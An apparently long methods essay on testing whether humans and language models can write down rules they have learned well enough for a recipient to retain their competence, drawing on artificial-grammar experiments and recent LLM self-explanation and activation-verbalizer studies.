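Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) provide a good template in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth buying a condo, and gave each character random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between these reports and the weights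 implied by the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains very little of the result.

Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. But nobody used the reports to make choices, so the correlations don't show how much competence the reports would transfer. An experimenter could find out by giving the reported weights to the original model and testing its choices.

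Fine-tuning can also damage the abilities that the test is meant to compare. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model only to state rules, it got 96 per cent of new rules completely right, up from none, but its direct predictions fell to chance. When trained on both tasks together, the model got 97 per cent of rules and 98 per cent of predictions right. An experimenter who fine-tunes a source on labels should therefore check that it can still clearly explain, in writing, something it knew before.

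A source can also learn by acting in an environment. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) contrasts learning from fixed evidence with settings in which agents design their own tests of a rule. The second kind of setting is closer to how AI agents work in practice, but two sources may gather different evidence, and neither may gather enough. In one case in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), an agent running Opus 5 failed once to fuse some gems and concluded "never combine tier-3 gems". It then stopped exploring and repeated the same plan. A recipient that followed this advice might play as badly as the source, which would give a retained share of 1.

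Some agents write what they learn as programs, including the one in *Schema* (2026), which solved all 21 public games in a collection with hidden rules. A recipient that only runs such a program doesn't have to interpret anything, so its score is weak evidence of how well the source explains in words. Fine-tuning the source on a random rule seems the cleanest option for measuring explanation itself.

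### Rules that are easy to state

In the finite-state experiments, partners given the learners' instructions scored well below the learners themselves. Mathews and colleagues found a very different pattern in Experiment 4 of the same 1989 work, which used a grammar that paired letters across the two halves of a string.

Suppose that A pairs with D, B with E, and C with F, and that each letter in the first half of a string needs its partner in the same place in the second half. A string that begins BDCA must then continue EAFD. Since the first half can contain any letters in any order, any two letters can be neighbours in a valid string. Remembering which letters often occur together therefore doesn't help here, although it is enough to do fairly well on Reber's grammar.

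People who only memorized strings made 9.29 violations, close to the 10 expected from random choice. The group that memorized strings and then searched for rules made 1.51, and 75 to 80 per cent of that group stated each rule. People who found the pairings could usually describe them, and those who didn't find them learned almost nothing useful.

This experiment had no yoked subjects, so it gives no retained share to compare with the 0.72 from Experiment 1. A partner told which letters go together would probably have done very well, since the task requires only a short list of pairings, whereas a finite-state grammar involves many small facts about which letters can follow which.

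Testing a source on both kinds of rule is therefore worthwhile. If the share is low even for a rule that fits in one sentence, the request for an explanation or the recipient may be at fault. If it is high for the short rule and low for the grammar, the difficulty more likely lies in putting many small regularities into words. The memorizers' result also shows why the source's training matters. Their lead over random choice was less than one violation, so a test of their instructions would have had almost nothing to measure.

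### Artificial languages for GPT-4o and o3-mini

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, three artificial-language tasks from psychology and then questioned them about the patterns. Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the tasks illustrate several design problems.

The first task was about plurals. The models read 13 short paragraphs containing nine made-up nouns. In one version, five nouns formed their plural with the regular ending -ka and four had their own endings. In the other, three were regular and six were exceptions. The models then filled in plurals for six new nouns, and Ma and Xu asked the models how they had decided and what patterns they had noticed. Each model did each version 15 times.

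| | Used -ka, five regular nouns | Named -ka as regular | Used -ka, three regular nouns | Named -ka as regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 10 of 15 runs | 56.7% | 7 of 15 runs |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 0 of 15 runs | 5.0% | 0 of 15 runs |
| Human adults | 65.0% | not compared | 51.7% | not compared |

In the first version, GPT-4o used -ka for two-fifths of the new plurals but never identified it as the regular ending. In six of the 15 runs it recognized that some regular pattern existed, and in some runs it named both -ka and -po. This looks like competence without explanation, but the 15 runs are closer to three independent ones. Ma and Xu ran each of three random paragraph orders five times and set GPT-4o to pick its most likely word at every step, which makes repeated runs nearly identical.

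The task also has no right answer. The ending -ka made up 75.5 per cent of the plurals in the first version and 59.2 per cent in the second, and both o3-mini and human adults used it at roughly those rates. A learner that always used -ka would follow the rule more strictly but match the examples less well. Before computing a retained share, an experimenter would have to decide whether success means following the rule or matching the examples.

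In the second task, each sentence had two phrases, each made of a marker word followed by a content word. Each marker went with its own set of content words. After reading 24 correct sentences, the models judged 96 new ones, half of them ungrammatical. GPT-4o accepted about 60 per cent of the grammatical sentences and none of the others, for an accuracy of about 80 per cent. It could explain the difference between markers and content words, and part of the word order, but not which markers went with which content words. A recipient following this explanation would accept wrongly paired sentences that GPT-4o had rejected.

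The o3-mini model rejected nearly everything, so its accuracy was about 50 per cent. Yet when Ma and Xu asked it to correct ungrammatical sentences, it succeeded almost every time by referring to the training examples. If it had written instructions for a recipient, it could have copied those examples into them, and the recipient could have looked well taught even though the source had failed the test.

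The third task used two finite-state grammars of different difficulty. Both models improved as they judged 120 strings with feedback on whether each answer was right, and both did better on the easier grammar. They were also more accurate about that grammar when asked questions such as which letters were likely to come first. Competence and explanation improved together, although the models could tell from the questions which features to think about.

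### Hidden rules in text games

Zheng and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash. A player reads accounts of earlier adventures, some of them irrelevant, and then must deal with a new character. In four of the eight tasks, the hidden rule determines which weapon to buy. In the other four, it determines which extra step to take, such as performing a ritual, and when to take it.

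Zheng and colleagues asked the models to explain the rule in their own words. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, graded each explanation as wrong, partly right or right, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two human raters agreed with these grades about as closely as they agreed with each other.

The score for playing is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency:

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options that a player would have to try to be certain of succeeding, and t is the attempt on which the player succeeds. With five options, the efficiency is 1 for success on the first attempt, 0.38 on the second, 0.17 on the third and 0 on the last. (The paper's own example gives 0.42 for the third attempt, apparently because it omits the −1 from the numerator.)

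Across six models and eight tasks, models that stated the rule better tended to play more efficiently (correlation 0.54). In people the correlation was 0.85, but only seven took part. For models on the tasks with hidden steps, it was 0.36, which could be due to chance.

The table shows some individual results. The last column is the average playing score I would expect from trying the options in random order, without repeating any or making other mistakes.

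| Player and task | Playing | Stating the rule | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, class sets weapon size and role sets colour | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash, one role overrides the usual weapon | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, class decides whether role sets size or colour | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, class sets the extra step and role sets its timing | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
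| People, one role overrides the usual weapon | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Trial and error would give almost as high an efficiency as GPT-5.4-mini's 0.35, so that score is weak evidence of competence the model could not explain. An efficiency of 0 means finding the right option last, and a player who knows nothing will usually find it sooner. Gemini's 0.60 is stronger evidence because it is well above what random attempts would give.

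Copying may still inflate such scores. When Zheng and colleagues varied the number of useful examples, scores on the task in GPT-5.4-mini's row rose and then fell while there were still too few examples to identify the rule. The scores tracked the chance of guessing correctly among the weapons that had already appeared. A model that learns to pick a familiar weapon has no rule to explain, so the test should include answers that never appear in the examples.

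GPT-OSS-120B had the opposite problem on the task with an extra step. It could partly describe the rule but almost never played efficiently. Playing requires several correct actions in a row, and a model that can give the right answer may still get one of those actions wrong. On the tasks with hidden steps, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy when asked directly for the answer was 0.27 higher than its playing score. People also lost points by mistyping names or going to the wrong place. Direct answers are a better test of an explanation, because otherwise a recipient's mistakes in play will count against the source's rules.

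### Rules that fit a model's answers but are wrong

An explanation can describe a source's answers accurately without containing the true rule. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave GPT-4 sets of objects that varied in size, colour and shape. Each object had a label for whether it fitted a made-up adjective such as "wudsy", and GPT-4 had to label the next set. Of the 112 rules used to assign the labels, 34 depended only on the object itself, such as "blue or small". The other 78 could also depend on the rest of the set, such as "same color as another object".

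When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling, its labels for the 34 simpler rules matched the rule it had stated 96.3 per cent of the time. But only 44.1 per cent of its final rules were equivalent to the true ones. When the true rule was "blue or small", it described small triangles and rectangles, which accounted for 70 per cent of the known labels. A recipient given this rule might reproduce GPT-4's labels almost perfectly, including the mistakes. The people who originally did this task generally gave descriptions much less specific than the rules they seemed to use.

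GPT-4 had probably learned too little about the 78 more complex rules for its explanations to transfer much. None of its final rules was right, although its labels matched its stated rules 95.5 per cent of the time in a sample. When it wasn't asked for the rule, its accuracy on the last quarter of the objects was 73.7 per cent, close to the 70.9 per cent that GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached on a shorter version of the test. The wrong rules therefore don't show that GPT-4 knew more than it could say. On the simpler rules, GPT-4 scored 98.7 per cent and GPT-2 scored 70.3 per cent, so GPT-4 did have something to explain.

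Asking for the rule also seems to have made GPT-4 worse at the task. Its accuracy fell from 98.7 to 93.4 per cent on the simpler rules and from 73.7 to 68.7 on the complex ones. Because it wrote the rule first, it may have followed an imperfect rule when it could have labelled the objects more accurately without one. That would also explain why its labels matched its rules so closely. If the source's score comes from the run that asked for rules, the transfer gap leaves out the loss of about five points. The experimenter should therefore measure the source's competence before asking for any rules, or in a separate conversation.

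## Eliciting the written rules

The way an experimenter asks for rules can change the retained share even when the source, recipient and test stay the same. A badly timed request or a tight word limit can lower the recipient's score even though the source could have written better rules. Allowing examples can raise the score without improving the rules.

### When and how often to ask

Asking the source for its rules after learning cannot affect what it learns, but it then has to recall everything at once. Asking during learning lets the source report a hunch while it is fresh, but may also lead it to form a rule.

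Perruchet and Pacteau (1991), in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, suspect that this happened to the learners studied by Mathews and colleagues. Those learners could still sort strings after the letters changed, which seems to require a rule that doesn't mention specific letters, such as "repeated letters come at the end". But they beat chance only after some trials with feedback on the new letters, and they apparently stated such rules only because the instructions asked for them. They may have remembered whole strings and worked out the rule when the experimenter gave them a reason to. A rule formed this way can still help a recipient, but it is not evidence that the source was already using it.

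The source's own score should therefore come from sources that nobody has asked for rules. With people, this requires a second group of learners. With a model, the experimenter can save copies during training, ask each copy for its rules, and continue training the original without asking it.

Telling people in advance to look for rules may matter less. In the second of their two experiments, Dienes and colleagues told half of the learners that the strings followed rules and that working these out would help. These learners sorted new strings no better than those who had only tried to memorize, and reported no better rules. The experiment had a more than 98 per cent chance of detecting a difference in sorting as large as the one Reber reported in 1976.

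Mathews's learners recorded instructions after every 10 of their 600 trials, or 60 times, whereas Dienes and colleagues asked only once. Repeated requests give the source more chances to mention a rule, but at some point it has nothing new to add. Spangher and colleagues face a similar problem when they search for useful fragments of a prompt and want to know how many they have missed. They use a formula for estimating the number of species in an area from repeated catches:

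N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

S is the number of different fragments found so far, f₁ is the number found exactly once, and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. The same formula could also apply to rules. Suppose a source states 12 different rules over several requests. If 4 came up once and 3 came up twice, the estimate is 13.5, so another request would probably add little. If 8 came up once and 2 came up twice, the estimate is 21.3, and stopping now would leave out many rules the source can state. The estimate tends to be too low, and it covers only rules this kind of request can bring out.

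Rules pooled from many requests may contradict each other. The source model should merge them, because an experimenter who decides which rule to keep adds their own knowledge.

### The reader, the length and the examples

Learners wrote less useful instructions when they did not know their partner's letters, as the lower shares in the fourth week of Mathews's second experiment show. Spangher and colleagues compared several forms of message and found that the best form also depends on the size of the model reading it. No form stood out for models with up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which applied even simple mechanical rules no better than chance. At 7 billion, an explanation of how the concept works was the best form for 47 per cent of concepts. At 70 billion, a full packet of name, definition, explanation and examples was best for 66 per cent. The request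 should therefore tell the source who the recipient is, what it will see, and that it cannot ask questions. Otherwise a low score may only mean that the source wrote for the wrong kind of reader.

A length limit affects some sources more than others. Reber's 1967 grammar has ten arrows, so a source that has learned the grammar can describe it completely in ten short statements. A source that has instead learned which triples of letters can occur would have to list 26 triples, so a limit of ten statements would make it leave out a good part of what it has learned.

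Longer text is not necessarily better, though. Spangher and colleagues tested 360 prompt fragments and found no correlation between a fragment's length and how much it improved performance. It seems best to give every source the same generous length limit, and to use a second, tighter limit to check whether the recipient's score depends on the limit.

Whether to allow examples is a harder choice. Dienes and colleagues point out that if a learner's instructions contain whole strings or parts of them, the novice may learn from these in the same way as the learner did. The novice's score then overstates how good the rules are. Banning examples also has drawbacks, because people naturally explain with examples and some rules are hard to follow without one.

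Examples do not always help. When Spangher and colleagues had models write their own examples for concepts that are hard to convey, the transmission score rose slightly for two models (by 0.011 and 0.007 bits) and fell for two others (by 0.023 and 0.018 bits). This evidence is indirect, because the receiving model never reads the message and has to reconstruct it from labels. An experimenter can avoid the dilemma by asking for two texts, one with examples and one without, and testing both.

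### Letting the source test and revise its rules

A source that can test its rules will usually write better ones. Spangher and colleagues' search method, for example, adds a fragment to a prompt only if the whole prompt then scores higher, removes any fragment whose deletion doesn't lower the score, and retries rejected fragments. It then checks the result on held-out data and returns to the original prompt if there is no improvement. With the same number of model calls, it beat existing methods of improving prompts by up to 14 per cent.

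The kind of feedback also matters. Spangher and colleagues chose some prompts by how well a second model could reconstruct them from labels, and others by a critic model's opinion. The prompts chosen by reconstruction gave more accurate labels in 99 comparisons and less accurate ones in 54. A source that revises its rules based on how a practice recipient uses them will probably do better than one that only rereads its draft.

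When the source revises its rules, the retained share reflects the search for better rules as well as what the source can write when asked. Checking the rules against the source's own answers should make the text a better description of what the source does. If the source sees the correct answers instead, it may add rules that it never used, and the share can rise above 1. In either case, the practice items must not appear in the test. Reporting the share for both the first draft and the final text shows how much of the result came from revision.

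### Free report and direct questions

The wording of the request may matter more than any of these choices. In their first experiment, Dienes and colleagues showed 20 people 20 valid strings, one at a time, six times over. Another 20 people, the mixed group, saw the same strings in black and 20 invalid ones in red. Everyone then sorted 50 new strings twice.

The experimenters then asked for a *free report*, in which people stated their rules without prompts about particular cases. They asked how people had decided, what strategies they had used, and what rules they thought the strings followed, even if they were unsure. They urged people to be as complete as possible and taped the answers.

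The experimenters scored each report by applying its rules to each test string themselves. They ignored advice that gave no definite answer, such as sounding the string out to see if it makes a word. When no rule covered a string, they counted it as half right, which is what guessing would give on average. Three judges who scored the same 20 reports agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88.

In the last task, the experimenters showed people the beginnings of strings, zero to five letters long, and asked whether each of the five letters could come next and how sure they were. To predict how someone would sort a whole string, the experimenters added up that person's confidence in each of its letters, counting it as negative if the person had said the letter could not occur there. They divided the total by the string's length and predicted "valid" if the result was above the person's average.

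| Measure | Saw only valid strings | Saw valid and invalid strings |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting new strings | 65% | 60% |
| Freely reported rules, applied mechanically | 55% | 52% |
| Sorting predicted from next-letter answers | 63% | 59% |

The freely reported rules preserved about a third of the first group's accuracy above the 50 per cent baseline and a fifth of the second's. The next-letter answers preserved nearly nine-tenths in both groups. The shares for the freely reported rules are much lower than the 0.72 from Mathews's first experiment, but those learners had practised for weeks with feedback, so the experiments differed in more than how learners were asked.

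The average report scored lower than a single rule would have. Eight of the 50 test strings were invalid because they began with R, T or X. Someone who reported only that such strings are invalid would have scored 58 per cent, by getting those 8 right and half of the other 42 by guessing. Many people must therefore have left this rule out or added rules that were wrong.

The score also depends on how the experimenter interprets a statement. "Strings start with M or V" could simply mean that strings starting with other letters are invalid, which gives the same 58 per cent. If the experimenter also takes it to mean that every string starting with M or V is valid, the score is 66 per cent, slightly above the first group's actual sorting score.

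### One store of knowledge or two

A gap between sorting and free report might mean that people have two stores of knowledge, one of which they cannot put into words. Dienes and colleagues favour a single store that free report taps poorly, mainly because whatever changed one of their three measures (sorting, reported rules and next-letter answers) changed the others too. People who had seen invalid strings did worse on all three. In the second experiment, some learners had to say a random digit every two seconds while studying. Their sorting fell from 69 to 62 per cent, the score of their reported rules from 57 to 52, and their next-letter answers from 66 to 57.

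The paper compares the gap to the familiar difference between recalling something and recognizing it. When people sort a string or judge a possible next letter, they can see the material and only have to recognize it. In free report, they have to retrieve everything unaided. By the paper's count, a six-letter string offers up to 21 associations that might be useful, and people may hold many of them with little confidence, so they probably couldn't list them all in one sitting.

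The argument is reasonable, but the digit experiment supports it less than it seems to. Scores for sorting and free report fell by similar amounts, 7 and 5 points, which suggests equal damage. But free report kept 7/19 (0.37) of sorting's lead over guessing without the digits and only 2/12 (0.17) with them, which suggests that free report suffered more. Its score with the digits, 52 per cent, is too close to guessing for the data to settle which is right. Dienes and colleagues leave open whether the problem is retrieving a lot of uncertain knowledge quickly or a deeper mismatch between the knowledge and the report.

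Either way, a low share from free report does not show that the source couldn't have said more. Direct questions recover more, but they also give the source information. For example, asking which letter may come next tells the source what form the rules take, and the experimenter could think of that question only because they knew the grammar. The open request should come first, as it did here, and the two results be kept separate.

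### Whether marking a string states a rule

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey disagreed with Arthur Reber's group about a method halfway between free report and direct questions. Dulany's participants marked the part of a string that they thought made it valid or invalid. The proportion of each person's marks that were right predicted their sorting score without significant error. Dulany's group thought the marks were conscious rules, while Reber's group thought they were justifications made up afterwards.

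The dispute is partly about labels, because marking is a kind of recognition and psychologists disagree about whether recognition tests conscious knowledge. Dienes and colleagues note that researchers treat sorting itself as a test of implicit knowledge in grammar experiments and of explicit knowledge in some reaction-time experiments. They prefer to ask which tasks can bring the knowledge out. People did well on their next-letter test even when they saw no letters or only one, so they didn't need to see a whole string to know which parts were acceptable.

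A mark doesn't give someone else a rule to use. *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) gives the example of a person who crosses out the T in MVRTR. They may think that T is never allowed, that it can't be the fourth letter or the last but one, or that it can't follow R. These rules classify other strings differently. MTV is valid, but a recipient who had read "T is never allowed" would reject it, while one who had read "T can't follow R" would not make that mistake.

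Perruchet and Pacteau tested how far knowledge of letter pairs could explain such sorting scores. In their first experiment, people who had studied only the pairs scored 61.0 per cent and people who had studied whole strings scored 59.3. These figures exclude test strings that began with a forbidden letter, which the pairs group could not have spotted.

In the second experiment, everyone studied whole strings. Some invalid test strings contained a forbidden pair, and others contained only permitted pairs, with one in the wrong place. The score was the percentage of invalid strings rejected minus the percentage of valid strings rejected, so guessing gives 0. People scored 19.6 on the strings with a forbidden pair and 7.0 on those with a misplaced one. They therefore succeeded mostly by knowing which pairs were permitted, though they also knew a little about position, mainly for the first pair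 in a string.

The third experiment asked new participants, who had studied the whole strings, to rate all 25 possible pairs from "sure I didn't see this" to "sure I did". Perruchet and Pacteau then simulated a person who rejects any string containing an unrecognized pair. On the test strings from the first experiment, again excluding those that began with a forbidden letter, the simulation scored 18.9 and real people 17.2. On the strings with forbidden pairs from the second experiment, the simulation scored 18.5 and real people 19.6. Reber objected that they had adjusted the cutoff for "unrecognized" to make the results fit. Perruchet and Pacteau answered in 1991 that they had adjusted it to match how many strings people rejected, not how accurately they did so.

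The experimenters concluded that people's conscious knowledge of pairs is enough to explain their sorting. They also conceded that someone may recognize a pair from a vague feeling of familiarity, which is hardly conscious knowledge. That doubt matters little for a test of explanations, because a recipient can use a table of rated pairs, and the simulation used it about as successfully as the learners used their own knowledge. But the experimenters chose the questions and supplied the rule for combining the answers, so the result is better evidence of what good questions can get out of a source than of what the source would write by itself.

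### What language models write when asked

Language models show a similar gap between recognizing a rule and writing it. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave OpenAI models lists of five words and labeled each list according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". To check that a model had learned the rule and not something similar, they also tested it on altered lists, for example with a word misspelled or translated into Spanish. They finished most of the work by June 2023, so the results describe older models.

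Each model then had to explain the three kinds of rule it had applied best. The table shows the three largest models. The first column of figures gives accuracy on lists altered in a way the model had not seen in its examples.

| Model | Labelling altered lists | Choosing the right rule from two | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 100% | 72% |

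GPT-3 labelled the lists almost as well as GPT-4, but it could rarely write the rule and did no better than chance at picking the rule from two options. GPT-4 always picked the right rule, but more than a quarter of the time it failed to write it.

Fine-tuning sharpened the contrast. Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 until it scored above 90 per cent on ten kinds of rule, for both ordinary and altered lists. In 200 attempts it never stated a rule that matched its behaviour. They then trained it on correct explanations for nine of the kinds and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. It still scored zero on seven of the ten and above 15 per cent on only one.

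These figures don't measure the share of competence retained, and explanations can still be useful when the score is zero. If the rule is "starts with 'lizard'" and the model writes "contains 'lizard'", a grader marks it wrong, but a recipient would label most ordinary lists correctly.

Newer models are much better than older ones at stating rules, but they seem to trail people by more at stating rules than at using them. In the text games of Zheng and colleagues, the seven human players beat the best model by 13 per cent on average at playing and by 30 per cent at stating the hidden rule. The two closed models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, were lighter versions, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the gap may already be smaller.

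Larger models seem to pass on most concepts better. Spangher and colleagues measured how well 14 models, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, passed 1,270 concepts to each other. They classed 321 as already transmissible and 884 as still improving with model size. The other 65 levelled off below the score for simple mechanical rules, and GPT-5.6, which is far stronger than any of the 14, did not raise any of them above that score. Many of these 65 depend on social identity or on a community's shared knowledge, such as its in-jokes. People still agreed moderately or well on 76 per cent of the 37 concepts for which Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement.

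### Training a model to explain itself

If asking is not enough, training may help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about their own workings that researchers can answer by experiment. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to give the new answer.

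After training, the copy got both parts right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model given the same training, reached 58.1 per cent. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers chose the questions so that about half of the answers changed.

A second task used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers replaced some of the activations for a sentence about Paris with those for a sentence about Rome, and the copy had to predict the effect on the output. The copy was right 64.0 per cent of the time, Llama 54.1 per cent, and the untrained model 5.0 per cent.

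Qwen's advantage over Llama suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that another model lacks. For the hints, this access may be as simple as a copy of Qwen working out how it would answer without the hint, since the original will usually answer the same way. Llama has to learn Qwen's habits from examples.

None of these tasks required the model to state the rules of a whole task, so it is uncertain how much the method would raise a retained share. The same general approach failed with GPT-3, which is a reason for caution, though GPT-3 was a far weaker model. An experimenter who tries the method should train the source to explain some tasks and test its explanations of others. The resulting share measures what the source can explain after this training, and should be reported alongside the share from a plain request.

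### Text decoded from activations

It might be possible to get the rules without asking the source model to write them. Several methods feed the source's activations into a second model, the *verbalizer*, which describes them in words. The description could contain knowledge missing from the source's own explanations, or only what the verbalizer learned in its own training or can infer from the source's input.

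In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two of these methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. As a control, they gave the same model the input text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the better method and the control both averaged 64 per cent. With Ministral-8B, the method averaged 61 per cent and the control 68. The verbalizer may just be recovering the input text from the activations. When the researchers trained another model to reconstruct that text from the activations, a model given only the reconstruction did about as well as the better method on most question types.

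A fairer test needs facts that only the first model knows. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained a model on their biographies. Both methods scored 0 per cent on every kind of question when working from that model's activations. They also reversed this, so that the verbalizer knew the invented people and the first model didn't. A faithful description would contain none of these facts, but the verbalizers gave the "right" answer in 12 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the method and the question.

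The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly short factual questions, so larger or better-trained verbalizers may do better. But the results suggest two controls when using decoded text as an explanation. If the source learned from examples in its prompt, the verbalizer should also try to write the rules from those examples alone, since it may work them out itself. If the source learned by fine-tuning, the verbalizer should also describe the original model's activations on the same inputs. Only the recipient's gain over the relevant control can count as knowledge recovered from the source's activations.

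## Choosing the recipient and separating poor rules from poor rule-following

When a recipient scores badly with an explanation, either the explanation is poor or the recipient has failed to follow it. One recipient's score is not enough to tell which. An experimenter can find out by giving the same explanation to several recipients, including a computer program that follows the rules exactly.

### Who should use the explanation

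| Recipient | What its score helps to find out | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Human novice | Whether people can do the task from the text | Misreading, tiredness, rules the novice makes up |
| Fresh copy of the source | How much of what the source learned is in the text | The copy may understand vague wording that nobody else would |
| Weaker model | Whether a cheaper model could do the task with the text | It may fail to follow even good rules |
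| Model from another family | Whether the text makes sense without the source's habits | It may start out better or worse at the task |
| Program that applies the rules literally | What the written rules achieve by themselves | It ignores advice that is too vague to turn into code |

The fresh copy is the best default recipient because it differs from the source only in not having learned the task. But if the source writes that valid strings "look balanced", the copy may understand the phrase as the source meant it, while a person wouldn't know what to look for. Testing the same text on a model of similar ability from another family can help detect this problem. If both models perform equally well without the text but the copy improves much more with it, the text probably depends on something that only the source and its copy share.

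A weaker model is a sensible recipient if someone plans to use one, but a poor choice for judging the source. The smallest models that Spangher and colleagues tested applied even simple mechanical rules no better than chance, so a retained share of 0 from such a model would not be evidence that the text was poor. Human novices can inflate the result, because a person may make up additional rules even without being told which answers are right (Druhan and Mathews, 1989, *THIYOS*). A later section covers experiments that cross many writers of procedures with many users.

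### Splitting the transfer gap

*Mechanical application* means applying the written rules exactly as stated and guessing wherever no rule applies. Let M be the score this produces. Subtracting M from T and adding it back splits the transfer gap in two:

T − E = (T − M) + (M − E)

T − M measures how far the rules in the text fall short of the source, even when followed without mistakes. M − E measures the further loss from the recipient's mistakes in following them.

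The 1991 grammar experiments by Dienes and colleagues supply the first two scores. The learners who had seen only valid strings sorted new ones with T = 0.65, and their freely reported rules, applied mechanically, gave M = 0.55. Nobody gave those reports to novices, so the recipient's score here is invented. If novices had scored E = 0.52, the split would be

0.65 − 0.52 = (0.65 − 0.55) + (0.55 − 0.52)

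or 0.13 = 0.10 + 0.03. About three-quarters of the gap would come from the text. Perfect rule-following would gain the novices only 3 points, so it would make more sense to work on the instructions than to train the novices.

Now suppose the invented score is 0.58. The gap is 0.07, T − M is still 0.10, and M − E is −0.03, which means the recipients did better than the literal rules. They may have acted on advice that the program had to ignore, learned something from example strings in the text, or sensibly guessed which of two conflicting rules to trust. The difference could also be due to chance. The standard error of M in the 1991 experiment was 0.01, and if the recipients' were 0.02, a difference of 0.03 would be only about 1.3 standard errors.

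A value near zero doesn't show that the recipients followed the rules faithfully, because mistakes and good guesses can cancel out. It helps to count separately the strings for which some rule gives a definite answer. The counts below are invented to fit M = 0.55 and E = 0.58 on a test of 50 strings.

| Right answers | 25 strings that a rule decides | 25 strings that no rule decides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
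| Program | 15 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Recipient | 13 | 16 | 29 |

This recipient lost 2 strings, or 0.04, by misapplying the rules, and gained 3.5, or 0.07, by using its own judgement on the remaining strings. The −0.03 above is the loss minus the gain, so it understates how often the recipient broke the rules.

*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) makes a similar separation for models that rewrite a text using word-replacement rules. Earlier work by the same researchers marked each word that a rule should change as either right or wrong. This did not distinguish wrong replacements from cases where the model had lost its place in the text, and it ignored changes to words that no rule covered. The newer work measures all three separately. A recipient can also lose its place in a grammar test if it gives answers for 50 strings in one reply, because skipping one string can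 shift every later answer. Asking about one string at a time removes this error.

The comparison can also be unfair if the program guesses whenever no rule decides a string. If untaught recipients score above chance, a recipient with useless rules will still beat the program. The experimenter can instead credit the program with the untaught recipients' average score on the strings that no rule decides. If that average were 60 per cent in the example, M would be (15 + 15)/50 = 0.60, and M − E would change from −0.03 to 0.02. Both versions of M are worth reporting.

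### When the rules are too vague to apply literally

Dropping advice that gives no definite answer, as Dienes and colleagues did, is consistent, but it lowers M and makes the text seem less informative than a human reader would find it. An experimenter who drops rules should report how many. Before the test, the source can restate each vague rule in the form "if a string has this feature, call it valid". When a rule has two reasonable readings, as with the statement about starting letters in the previous section, the experimenter can score both and report the range.

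Once a rule is in a formal language, a computer can apply it without error. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of how language models discover and use rules, therefore finds little reason to have a language model apply formal rules. Translating ordinary sentences into code still takes judgement, but a model can do much of this. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model turned one sentence of a policy into an executable rule in five separate runs. All five rules passed six hidden test cases, though two of the rules passed only after the model fixed a syntax error.

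In a test of explanations, someone who has read only the explanation should write the hidden cases, and the translator should repair code only when it doesn't run or doesn't match the text. Suppose the source wrongly writes that T is never allowed. If the translator has to revise its code until it agrees with the true grammar, it will correct the source's mistake, and M will be too high.

Using a strong model instead of code to apply the rules to each string can inflate M. The model may recognize an odd rule as a slip and silently correct it, or supply an obvious rule that the source forgot. If it sees all the test strings together, it may also notice patterns in them. An inflated M makes the text look more complete than it is, so too much of the gap is attributed to the recipient.

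*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) gives an example of this kind of repair. One model wrote plans for solving grade-school maths problems, and another carried them out. Plans with the right strategy but wrong numbers lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, presumably because the second model took the numbers from the problem itself. A program that followed those plans literally would have got most of the answers wrong.

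If a model has to apply the rules, the experimenter can show it one string at a time and require it to quote the rule that decides the answer or say that no rule applies. The experimenter can also include a few deliberately false rules to test whether the model follows them. If the instructions say that every valid string contains an X and the model still accepts strings without one, it isn't applying the rules literally. It is safer to have the model write code that implements the rules without seeing any test strings, because it then can't adjust the rules to fit them.

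### Giving the recipient the true rule

Even a perfect explanation may not help a recipient that can't apply it. In the *true-rule check*, the recipient gets the correct rule instead of the source's explanation and is tested on the same items. If the recipient's score barely rises above the untaught baseline, a low retained share is weak evidence about the source.

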